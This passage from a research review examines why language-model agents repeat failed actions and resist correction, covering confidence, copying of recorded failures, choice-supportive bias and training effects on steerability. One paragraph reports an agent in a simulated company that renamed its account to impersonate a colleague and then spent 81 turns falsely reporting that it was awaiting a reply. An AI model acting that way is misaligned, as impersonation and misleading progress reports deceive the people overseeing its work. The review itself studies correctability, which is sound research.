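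| Probability before the sentence | Switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the sentence's content.

This supports the claim that low entropy predicts persistence. Okcu and colleagues measured confidence before the contradiction, whereas Jiang and colleagues may have measured it afterwards. Part of the pattern arises because the model is both more confident and harder to redirect late in its reasoning. The correlation between confidence and switching shrank from −0.42 to −0.18 when the researchers controlled for position in the reasoning, but it remained statistically significant.

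The sentence had a large effect even on confident choices. If one move has a probability of at least 0.95, the second choice has at most 0.05, so reversing the preference takes a log-odds shift of at least 2.9 nats. The sentence gave no reasons, yet it reversed the preference in more than half the cases. A fixed shift in log-odds would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that confident models give contradiction less weight.

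The sentence also appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where the model may treat it differently from a critic's warning or an error message. The researchers named the second choice whether or not it was a good move, so switching to it was not always an improvement. A model that changes its action because of one unsupported sentence would be as easy to mislead as to correct.

### When the better option switches

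An agent may also have to notice from its results alone that an action has stopped working. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tests this with a game in which a space explorer repeatedly chooses between two planets, E and V. Each choice wins or loses 100 coins. At first, E wins 80% of the time and V 20%. In a second state the planets are equally good, and in a third the original odds are reversed.

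The game changed state once the model had picked the target planet, usually the better one, in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The three states repeated in a cycle on the fixed schedule, while on the random schedule the next state was either of the other two. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule. They saw the full history of choices and results but could output only one letter, so they could not reason in writing.

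The table compares them with human players. Perseveration is the number of consecutive times a player chose the formerly better planet after a change. The table also gives the expected loss, over up to 20 trials after a change, from not choosing the better planet.

| Player | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Cost of a change (coins) | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
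| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| Humans | reference | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time but seldom switched after a loss. Staying after a loss is often sensible, because even the better planet loses one time in five. Gemini switched less than half as often as people did and won almost as many trials on the random schedule. But DeepSeek's persistence clearly hurt its score. It won only 84 trials on the fixed schedule, while random choices would win 125 on average. The rules penalize persistence because a state runs for the full 16 trials unless the player chooses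 well enough to end it early.

No state lasts longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's average perseveration counts of 20 and 27 must include choices made after a further change, when the old planet may have been the better one again. The count also stops the first time a player chooses another planet, so a player who sometimes chooses at random will appear more flexible.

#### Learning from losses and sharp choices

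Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a simple learning model to the choices to find out what made the players persist. It gives each planet a value Q, which moves after each result r (+1 or −1) by

Q ← Q + η(r − Q),

with separate learning rates η for wins and losses. The probability of choosing E is then

P(E) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_E − Q_V))).

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a large β makes the choices sharper.

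The fitted learning rate for losses was about 0.03 for DeepSeek, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.76 for people. DeepSeek's choices therefore look like a failure to update, since a loss hardly changed its fitted values. Gemini learned about as much from losses as from wins, but its β, which measures how strongly choices favor the higher-valued option, was 7.4 to 8.5, compared with 1.3 for people. If one planet's value is 0.5 higher than the other's, an agent with a β of 8.5 has a 99% chance of choosing it, compared with 66% for a β of 1.3. GPT-5.2's learning rate for losses was between those of the other two models, and its choices also very strongly favored the higher-valued planet.

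A concentrated distribution is one possible cause of slow switching, and weak learning from bad results is another. Both are inferences from the models' choices, and the models' output probabilities were not measured. The estimates also depend on the learning model. Gemini's highest β fell from 8.5 to 5.6 in a second version, where a loss on one planet also raised the value of the other. A high β, like a low temperature, can't by itself explain why an agent still prefers the old option.

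### Narrative lock-in

An agent could also accept the feedback as accurate but fit it into a mistaken account of the situation. *Let It Go*, an ICML 2026 paper, calls this narrative lock-in. The agent forms a fluent, self-consistent explanation early, treats it as fact, and then interprets new evidence, plans and acts on that basis. User corrections, critics and prompts to reflect may fail because they can inherit the same false premise.

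This could make an agent resist correction even if it isn't very certain of its action. By Bayes' rule, an error message that follows 95% of wrong calls but only 5% of right ones justifies a shift of 2.9 nats in the log-odds that the call was wrong. If the agent has concluded that the server is unreliable and so expects an error after 80% of right calls too, the same message justifies a shift of only 0.17 nats. The agent then believes that the error occurred but wrongly attributes it to the server.

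A run described by Wang, Wen and colleagues fits this explanation. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each turn without a reply was consistent with its story that Alex had received the message but not yet answered.

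There is still little direct evidence for narrative lock-in. *Let It Go* describes experiments designed to trigger it in eight kinds of task and four models, and reports that the pattern is reproducible, but calls these results preliminary. To show that the early account causes the resistance, researchers would have to give the same correction to agents that are equally confident in the same wrong action, only some of which have already written an explanation for it. They would also have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having the failed action in the context, which may itself encourage copying.

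### What each diagnosis implies for a remedy

If the agent's belief is wrong, the remedy has to change the belief. EVU does this by making the agent compare the result with what it expected. *LAMB* (2026) has the agent keep several hypotheses about its surroundings and uses failed actions as evidence against some of them. In ALFWorld, 20% of actions under PABU, an earlier method, were retries of recently failed actions. Under *LAMB*, none were, although its agent re-examined places slightly more often.

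An agent may accept that it failed and still not know why. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave robot-controlling agents tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns the unusual way. After a failed attempt, the agents learned only that they had failed. On two of the tasks, frontier models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake again in about 90% of later attempts. Fresh agents that were told the hidden cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs. Naming the cause would therefore help these agents more than telling them more forcefully that they had failed. The two tasks were unusually hard, however. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of tasks at the first attempt and 87% within three.

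If a false account is shaping how the agent reads its feedback, something that doesn't share that account should check the agent's work. A critic that reads only the agent's summary could easily repeat its mistake. *Let It Go* proposes a system called Nexus, which logs the agent's actions, keeps a separate record of the state of the task, and intervenes when the agent's claims don't match the evidence.

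When an agent has the facts right but takes the wrong action, restating the facts may not be enough. The remedy depends on what is missing between the facts and the action. In Li, Krishnan and Padman's rule-based situations, the facts were scattered through the transcript. Appending JEV's own answers to the factual questions raised its accuracy from 79% to 97%, and having a program apply the rules to those answers raised it to almost 100%.

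In ALFWorld, adding the correct facts improved JEV's choices by only 5 points, while adding the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the fridge, improved them by 16. A reminder of the facts had much less to correct here because these were ordinary decisions, unlike the neglected observations in which Wang, Leong and colleagues had found false beliefs. A guardrail that recommends a next step may help such an agent more than one that only explains what went wrong.

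Extra facts can make an agent less accurate. When the agent had seen one needed object but not another, a correct list of facts, including the places it had not yet searched, lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 66% to 34%. The model tended to search when it should have fetched the object it had already found. Before adding a reminder to an agent's context, developers can ask the model about the flagged fact in a separate request. If it answers correctly but still repeats the action, the reminder is unlikely to be the right fix.

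## Does having written an action make the agent more likely to repeat it?

Having written an action sometimes makes an agent more likely to repeat it. Small models often become more likely to write a failed action once it is in the transcript, but mainly when they were initially unlikely to choose it. If the action was already a likely choice, the record of its failure tends to make a repeat less likely, though repeats remain common. Larger models grow more confident in their first answer and change it less when they can see it. An agent may therefore resist correction because of what its context contains as well as its initial certainty.

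### Measuring the effect of a failure record

Gumaan measured how recording a failure changes the probability that a model will write the failed action again. The measure is called corrective gain:

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o)).

Here a is the failed action, C is the context before the attempt, and o is the error message. The gain is positive if the record made the action less likely, as it should, and negative if it made the action more likely.

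The record both puts the text of the failed action into the context and tells the model that the action failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether the call had worked. This splits the change into two terms:

- copying term = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message)) − log P(a | C)
- meaning term = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error message)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message))

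The two terms add up to −G. Suppose an action has a log-probability of −20 before the attempt, −5 after the neutral message and −3 after the error message. The copying term is 15, the meaning term is 2, and the corrective gain G is −17. If the error message had steered the model away from the action, the meaning term would have been negative.

In another version, the message reported that the same call had succeeded. Comparing the results with those for the error message shows whether the model responds differently to success and failure.

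Gumaan tested models in the simulated office with twelve tools and in program repair, where a model had to write short Python functions and received the interpreter's real error output. In both, each failed action was a correct action with one change, such as a misspelled tool name or a flipped comparison. Every model therefore faced the same mistakes but had not made any of them itself.

### What happened to constructed mistakes

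All six models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the record of its failure was in their context. The call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.38 nats, or 1.03 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.8 times as probable on average.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the attempt, but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards.

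| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Failed call's share before | Failed call's share after | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

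Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. The other models also became more likely to repeat the call, but the increase was seldom large enough for greedy decoding to choose it.

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. It probably involves induction heads, parts of a language model that find earlier text matching what the model has just written and raise the probability of whatever followed that text. Once an agent starts a call the same way as the failed one, each copied token lengthens the match. Gumaan did not look inside the models to confirm this.

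The error messages did little to discourage repetition. In tool calling, they made a repeat slightly more likely than the neutral message did, perhaps because they contained the tool name and argument again. Only SmolLM2-135M was less likely to repeat a call after a failure message than after a success message. In program repair, the error output discouraged repetition slightly, but the tendency to copy was far stronger. The gain was again about −1 nat per token.

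Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call gained only 4.3 nats on average, about 13 fewer than the failed call.

#### The wording of the record

With two of the models, Gumaan changed the record to find out what caused the repetition. Shortening the error message to a category name made no clear difference, and neither did adding the tool's correct signature and a hint about the repair. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the call's log-probability by another 0.71 nats. Compared with recording the failure once, recording it twice raised the call's log-probability by 3.33 nats, and recording it three times raised it by 4.03 nats.

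In a further test, the record contained the failure of a different wrong call. The original call was then about 13.7 nats less likely than when the record contained its own failure. Most of the effect therefore came from the specific text in the record, not from the presence of a failure. The text's share may be even larger than this test suggests, because the two wrong calls had much of their text in common.

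#### Larger models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect weakened as model size increased. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this figure. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion. The experiment therefore does not show whether a failure record has this effect on current frontier models.

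### Likely and unlikely actions

The models would almost never have chosen the constructed mistakes. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so an average rise of 17.38 nats means the average started at −17.38 or below. That corresponds to a typical probability of less than 3 in 100 million. An agent's real mistakes, by contrast, are among its more likely choices when it writes them.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested whether this difference matters. Eight small models, including the earlier six, played Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The gain was again negative when the failed moves were constructed or drawn at random, averaging −1.38 nats per token, though not for every model. It was positive, at 1.34 nats per token, when the failed moves were each model's own most likely failing moves.

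Sorting the moves by their initial probability explains the reversal. The table shows how often greedy decoding chose the failed move. In the last column, the record described the failure but left out the move itself.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Chosen before the attempt | Chosen after the full record | Chosen after the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
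| above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The full record made unlikely moves more likely and likely moves less likely, removing most of the model's earlier preference between them. On average, each nat of difference in log-probability between two moves before the attempt shrank to about 0.18 nats afterwards. If one single-token move was initially 55 times as likely as another, a difference of 4 nats, it would on average be only about twice as likely after each had failed. With the description, each nat shrank to 0.75 nats, so the same move would still be about 20 times as likely.

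For these small models, initial confidence is a poor guide to how probable a failed action will be once it is recorded in the context. It still has some influence, since greedy decoding repeated 38% of the initially likely moves and 22% of the unlikely ones. The analysis was exploratory, and Gumaan notes that any new text in the context could weaken the link with earlier preferences. However, the description also added text and weakened the link much less.

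The effect may also depend on why the action failed. Recording an illegal move raised its log-probability by an average of 1.61 nats per token. For legal moves that led to a loss, the rise was only 0.39 nats, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and this result rests on only 23 game positions. Guardrails often flag actions that would run but would do harm, and these may be closer to losing moves than to illegal ones.

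#### A larger model and calls that worked

A larger model can be much less likely to repeat a call immediately when it has a record of making it. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. At 300 points in the agent's runs, they sampled its next action eight times, both with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

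These calls had not necessarily failed, and an agent that has lost a call's result may have good reason to make the call again. The experiment therefore does not test how the agent responds to an error. But the agent chose the calls itself, and the record made it less likely to repeat them, as the record also did for the likely moves in the games.

Having a record of its past actions did not prevent the agent from looping over whole runs. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. This happened in 29% of runs with the full history and in 57% of runs where the agent periodically replaced older steps with a summary. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. When the summaries included a list of past actions, loops still occurred in 52% to 63% of runs.

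### What changing the record achieves

Gumaan tried several remedies that change what the agent sees or what it can write:

- An instruction tells the agent not to repeat a failed call.
- A description replaces the failed call and its error message with a short note, for example that a call to `find_contact` failed because it did not recognise an argument's name.
- A clean restart deletes the failed step, so the agent tries again from the earlier context.
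- A ban leaves the transcript alone but prevents the agent from writing the same call again.

To enforce the ban, the program sets the probability of a failed call's last token to zero once the agent has written the rest of the call. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out corrected calls that begin with the same token.

In the test with constructed mistakes, replacing the failed call with a description removed 76% of the effect on average across the six models. For two models, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked slightly better, so the benefit came from leaving out the failed call, not from the explanation. The instruction made no measurable difference.

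Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The table shows exact repeats as a percentage of failed actions. Loops are runs that reached the step limit after repeating an action.

| Treatment of a failed call | Exact repeats | Ended in a loop | Tasks solved | Tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 31% | 29% | 42% | 67 |
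| Full record and instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% | 47 |
| Description | 16% | 8% | 33% | 64 |
| Clean restart | 80% | 67% | 33% | 69 |
| Full record and ban | 8% | 12% | 42% | 69 |
| Description and ban | 7% | 4% | 33% | 66 |

#### Clean restarts

A clean restart multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. With greedy decoding, the same model in the same context always produces the same action, so deleting a failure from the context guarantees that the agent will repeat it. The observed repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum. If an agent makes the same failed call at every step of a six-step run, five of its six failures are repeats, or 83%.

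The agent therefore repeated its own mistakes far less often with the full record than with no record. It still repeated them too often, but the record reduced these repeats, whereas it had increased repeats of constructed mistakes.

After a clean restart, an agent that samples its actions repeats a mistaken action with the same probability as it did initially. If that probability was 0.70, the agent will avoid the mistake on 30% of its next attempts, compared with only 1% if it was 0.99. Clean restarts are therefore least useful when the agent was confident, and they also discard the information in the error message.

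#### Fewer repeats without more solved tasks

The ban clearly reduced exact repeats but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In the file-writing run described earlier, the ban stopped the agent from writing the same faulty call, so the agent added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument and never solved the task. Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy by filtering out repeated answers, but their models were far more capable of finding the right answer.

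The description seemed to reduce repeats too, though with only 24 tasks the difference could be due to chance. A description can also leave out information the agent needs. If the mistake was in one value, the agent may have to see what it wrote to find the error.

The instruction did not clearly reduce repeats, but with it the agent solved 14 tasks instead of 10 and wrote fewer tokens. Gumaan does not explain this unexpected result, and the sample is small. Much of what went wrong was unrelated to repetition, since 18% of the agent's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call.

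None of these remedies adds much computation. The description and the ban require no extra model call, and the agent wrote about as many tokens with them as without them.

The games gave similar results when two small models chose their own moves. On average, 72% of failed moves were exact repeats with the full record, 71% with the instruction, 75% with the description and 94% after clean restarts. The ban cut exact repeats to 3%, but the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another, so 79% of all moves were still illegal, compared with 81% without the ban.

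A harness can also block a repeated call after the agent writes it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, returning the earlier result each time. The agent still proposed a repeated call in 71% of tasks, about the same as without the block, so the block saved tool calls but did not make the agent less inclined to repeat itself.

### When a model can see its own answer

A visible action can influence the next one through copying, but also because larger models give extra weight to an answer identified as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by having models reconsider an answer that was either visible or hidden.

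In the main experiment, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted so that its confidence matched its accuracy. They then asked the question again, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and let the model change its answer.

The second prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or named no answer. Kumaran and colleagues made up the advice, so they could test every combination of advice and accuracy on each of 2,000 questions.

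When the advice named no answer, the model never changed an answer it could see, but it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, judging from the published averages. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although this gave the model no new information about the city. The researchers call this choice-supportive bias.

#### Too much weight on contradiction

The same model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. When its first answer was hidden, contradictory advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supportive advice had only 1.10 times the justified effect. When the answer was visible, contradictory advice still had twice the justified effect, after allowing for the confidence the model gained from seeing its answer.

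The combination made the model too ready to abandon a hidden answer and much more attached to a visible one. Three other models showed the same tendency to keep visible answers, though contradiction nearly overwhelmed it in GPT-4o:

| Model | Changed a hidden answer after contradiction | Changed a visible answer after contradiction | Effect of contradiction, as a multiple of the justified amount (hidden answer) |
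|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

All four models are now old. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, a study of 19 models, also found that models may favour their earlier choices when judging options.

#### Initial confidence still matters

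Gemma's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before giving the advice, so the doubt about timing in Jiang and colleagues' experiment doesn't apply here. When Gemma's original answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the model almost always switched if its confidence was below a certain level and seldom did if it was above.

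The level depended on how accurate the adviser supposedly was. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

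At 50% accuracy, the advice was no better than a coin toss, yet it usually changed the model's answer when the model's confidence was below 0.77. At 70% accuracy, the advice justified a shift of 0.85 nats in the log-odds, but the model behaved as though it justified about 3.2. These results are good evidence that low initial entropy predicts resistance, at least for questions with two possible answers and an adviser who gives no reasons. They also show that a confident model may resist bad advice and that an unconfident one may accept uninformative advice.

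#### Is this just copying?

Simple copying cannot fully explain why Gemma kept its visible answers. In one control, the model had to pick which of two numbers was even, which it always did correctly. It changed its answer 8.8% of the time when the prompt showed its correct answer, and 74.5% of the time when the prompt showed the wrong answer as though the model had given it. Its answers therefore still depended on the question, although it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

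In another control, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias comes from a tendency toward self-consistency. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made Gemma more likely to disregard its answer.

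These results differ from those in the games, where writing a likely move into the transcript tended to lower its probability, even with a neutral acknowledgement. The models in the games were much smaller, and they were asked for a new move, which might suggest that the last one had not worked. Kumaran and colleagues only told the model that it could change its answer if it wanted to.

### Lower entropy after self-written text

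Reading its own text can also make a model more certain of what to write next, even when it isn't deciding whether to keep an earlier answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how five chat models continued their own answers and other models' answers to the same 20 questions. Each model's average token entropy was lowest when it read its own answers.

This comparison rules out that one model's writing is just more predictable in general. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats per token in models with about 70 billion. This difference therefore probably does not explain the repetition in Gumaan's models, which were all smaller than 2 billion, but in large models it could add to the effect of initial confidence.

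Part of the explanation seems to be surprise. A token's surprise is S = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token before reading it. G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying surprise to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They found that

(H′ − H)/H ≈ k(S − H)/H + β,

where H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and k and β are constants fitted to the data. Unsurprising tokens lower the entropy of what follows, and surprising ones raise it. In Llama-3.1-70B's chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as the model should have expected. Steering the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its output entropy, which supports a causal link.

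In a related test, the model had to continue an answer about a topic it had not chosen. For example, the request was to think of any food, and the answer it was given began by discussing haggis. The model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the request was about haggis. So a model can become less certain when it continues text that differs from what it would have written.

This may also help explain why entropy rose when Mou and colleagues' guardrail warned an agent, since the agent had not written the warning itself. But low entropy after self-written text does not show that the model is likely to repeat its last action, because the high-probability action could equally be the next sensible step.

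G. and Lindsey did not test agents. An agent's context alternates between its own words and tool results, documents and error messages, and they do not know whether or how this changes the effect.

### Separating the record from initial confidence

Either high initial confidence in an action or seeing that action in the transcript can lead an agent to repeat it after a correction. Let L be the log-odds of the original action before the attempt, c the change from seeing that action in the transcript, and s the reduction caused by the correction. The log-odds afterwards are L + c − s.

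Suppose s is 3 nats for both of these agents:

| Initial probability | Change from seeing the action (c) | Probability after correction | Probability after correction, action hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 nats | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 3.75 nats | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Both agents usually keep the original action, but only the first does so because it was confident at the start. Hiding the action while leaving the correction visible would help only the second agent.

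Real agents are unlikely to have a fixed value of c. In the games, seeing the failed move weakened the influence of initial confidence, because it raised the probability of unlikely moves and lowered that of likely ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, seeing the answer reinforced the effect of initial confidence. It made the model more confident, and the model's confidence beforehand still predicted whether it would switch.

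To separate the effect of initial confidence from the effect of seeing the written action, researchers would need to record the agent's probabilities before it acts, then give it the same correction with the action shown in full, replaced by a description, or attributed to another agent. If initial confidence predicted repetition equally well in all three versions, seeing the action probably would not explain the link between confidence and repetition. If the link appeared only when the agent could see its own action, hiding the action would be a more promising remedy than making the agent less certain.

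## How does training concentrate an agent's choices, and can training undo it?

Reinforcement learning concentrates an agent's choices because each update moves probability from less successful actions to more successful ones. This continues long after the agent is good at its task. Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant or agent, can also make the model less responsive to new information in its context. In one experiment, however, a little extra training restored this responsiveness and left most of the model's default preferences in place. Several training methods make agents more successful, but there is little evidence that they make agents easier to correct.

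### How rewards lower entropy

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for good outputs while penalising it for moving too far from its starting distribution. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the distribution that best balances the two aims:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. A larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger training.

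Suppose an agent starts with three equally likely actions. Action A succeeds every time, B succeeds 90% of the time and C 20% of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. The table applies the formula repeatedly with β = 1, starting each update from the result of the last:

| Updates | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Entropy (nats) | Average success | Log-odds, A against B |
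|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 70% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.373 | 0.011 | 0.72 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.119 | below 0.001 | 0.37 | 98.8% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 99.9% | 5 |

After five updates, the agent almost never chooses the bad action. Training then mostly shifts probability from one good action, B, to another, A. Between updates 20 and 50, the average success rate rises by only about one percentage point, but the log-odds of A over B rise from 2 to 5 nats. If the agent later meets a case where A is wrong, feedback that lowers these log-odds by 3 nats would make a greedy agent switch to B after 20 updates but not after 50. This assumes training doesn't change how strongly the feedback affects the agent, though it may well.

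Training can also favour one of two equally good actions. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose actions A and B always earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while C always earns 0 and has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both beat it by 0.2. But A is sampled three times as often as B, so if training adjusts the actions' scores directly, A's score rises three times as much on average, and the agent's preference for A grows.

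### When entropy rises again

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents' entropy fell at first, then surged and subsided in repeated cycles. In single-turn tasks such as mathematics, entropy typically falls during training and stays low.

In Li, Im and Li's explanation of the cycles, the agent first learns to write valid tool calls, which rules out many malformed outputs and lowers entropy. By this point, the model represents successful and failed runs in similar ways, so an update that makes a failed run less likely also makes similar successful runs less likely. The lost probability spreads over other outputs, and entropy surges. The runs then become more varied, and an update to one affects the others less, so training can concentrate on the successful ones again. That makes the runs more alike,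 which leads to the next surge.

Their measurements fit this account. Failed runs interfered with other runs more strongly just before a surge than after it, and valid runs became less likely during training.

When entropy surged, these agents repeated more sentences and more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the page, so higher entropy did not make them usefully flexible. Li, Im and Li reduced the surges by adding a training term, called SEAL, that pushes the model's representations of successful and failed runs apart. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, SEAL raised success by 2.8 points in ALFWorld and 3.1 points in WebShop. These gains in task success don't show whether the agents responded better to feedback.

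### Confident mistakes

Concentration does more harm because training can also make models confident in wrong answers, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum for Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and measured entropy at "critical tokens". These tokens, which make up 5% to 10% of the text, are among the most uncertain in an attempt, and training has clearly changed their probabilities.

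Average entropy at these tokens began at about 1.6 in both correct and incorrect attempts, then fell faster in the incorrect ones. By late in training, the models were more certain at critical points in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

GRPO may contribute to this concentration. When every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards equal the group average, so they provide no training signal. Updates from other questions can still sharpen the model's output distribution, including on the questions it gets wrong.

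As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the ones it finds hardest, so its incorrect attempts late in training come from a different mix of questions than its early ones. The measurements therefore do not show that any particular mistake became harder to correct.

Chen, Shen and colleagues changed the reward to discourage confident errors. Their method, ISPO, rewards high entropy at the critical tokens of incorrect attempts, with an extra penalty if entropy falls below a threshold. In correct attempts, it rewards confidence. A separate reward depends on how much the model's reasoning affects its answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% with ISPO and 44.1% with ordinary GRPO. The combined method therefore improved mathematical accuracy, but these results don't measure whether the model's remaining errors are easier to correct.

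### Responding to new information

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied in-context steerability, a skill similar to accepting a correction. It is the ability to use new information in the context to override prior expectations and shift the output distribution. They distinguish it from using examples to bring out something the model already knows, such as how to translate a sentence.

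One study compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pretrained models have only learned to predict text, while instruction-tuned ones have also had the developer's post-training. The tasks included predicting a person's opinions from earlier answers and estimating an unknown distribution from samples. On these tasks, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still learn from examples in general, but they had more trouble than the pretrained models when the examples called for an unfamiliar distribution.

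One task was to predict a person's answer to a survey question from up to 21 of that person's other answers. The pretrained Gemma model was right 42.1% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 40.4%, but the probabilities they gave to the person's actual answer differed much more. The average −log p for that answer was 1.50 nats with the pretrained model and 4.10 with the instruction-tuned one, which correspond to typical probabilities of 22% and less than 2%.

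This second measure exaggerates the loss of steerability, because it heavily penalises any model that is confidently wrong, even one that responds to new information. A drop in accuracy is better evidence that a model fails to respond, and accuracy fell much less. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning creates strong expectations that examples can't easily override, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two versions of each model differ in many aspects of their training.

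#### Changing only the training

Dierking and colleagues isolated the effect of one-sided training using nearly 3,000 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposing values, such as individual choice and duty to the group. They trained models to favour one side, then told them to answer according to one side or the other. A model counted as steerable on a dilemma only if it followed both instructions.

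After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen answers, Llama-3.1 almost never followed the instruction to take the other side. Its steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates and to 0.9% by the end of training. Steerability fell about as much on questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training.

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Stronger training reduced steerability more. Steerability stayed above 80% with the weakest training but fell below 25% with the strongest.

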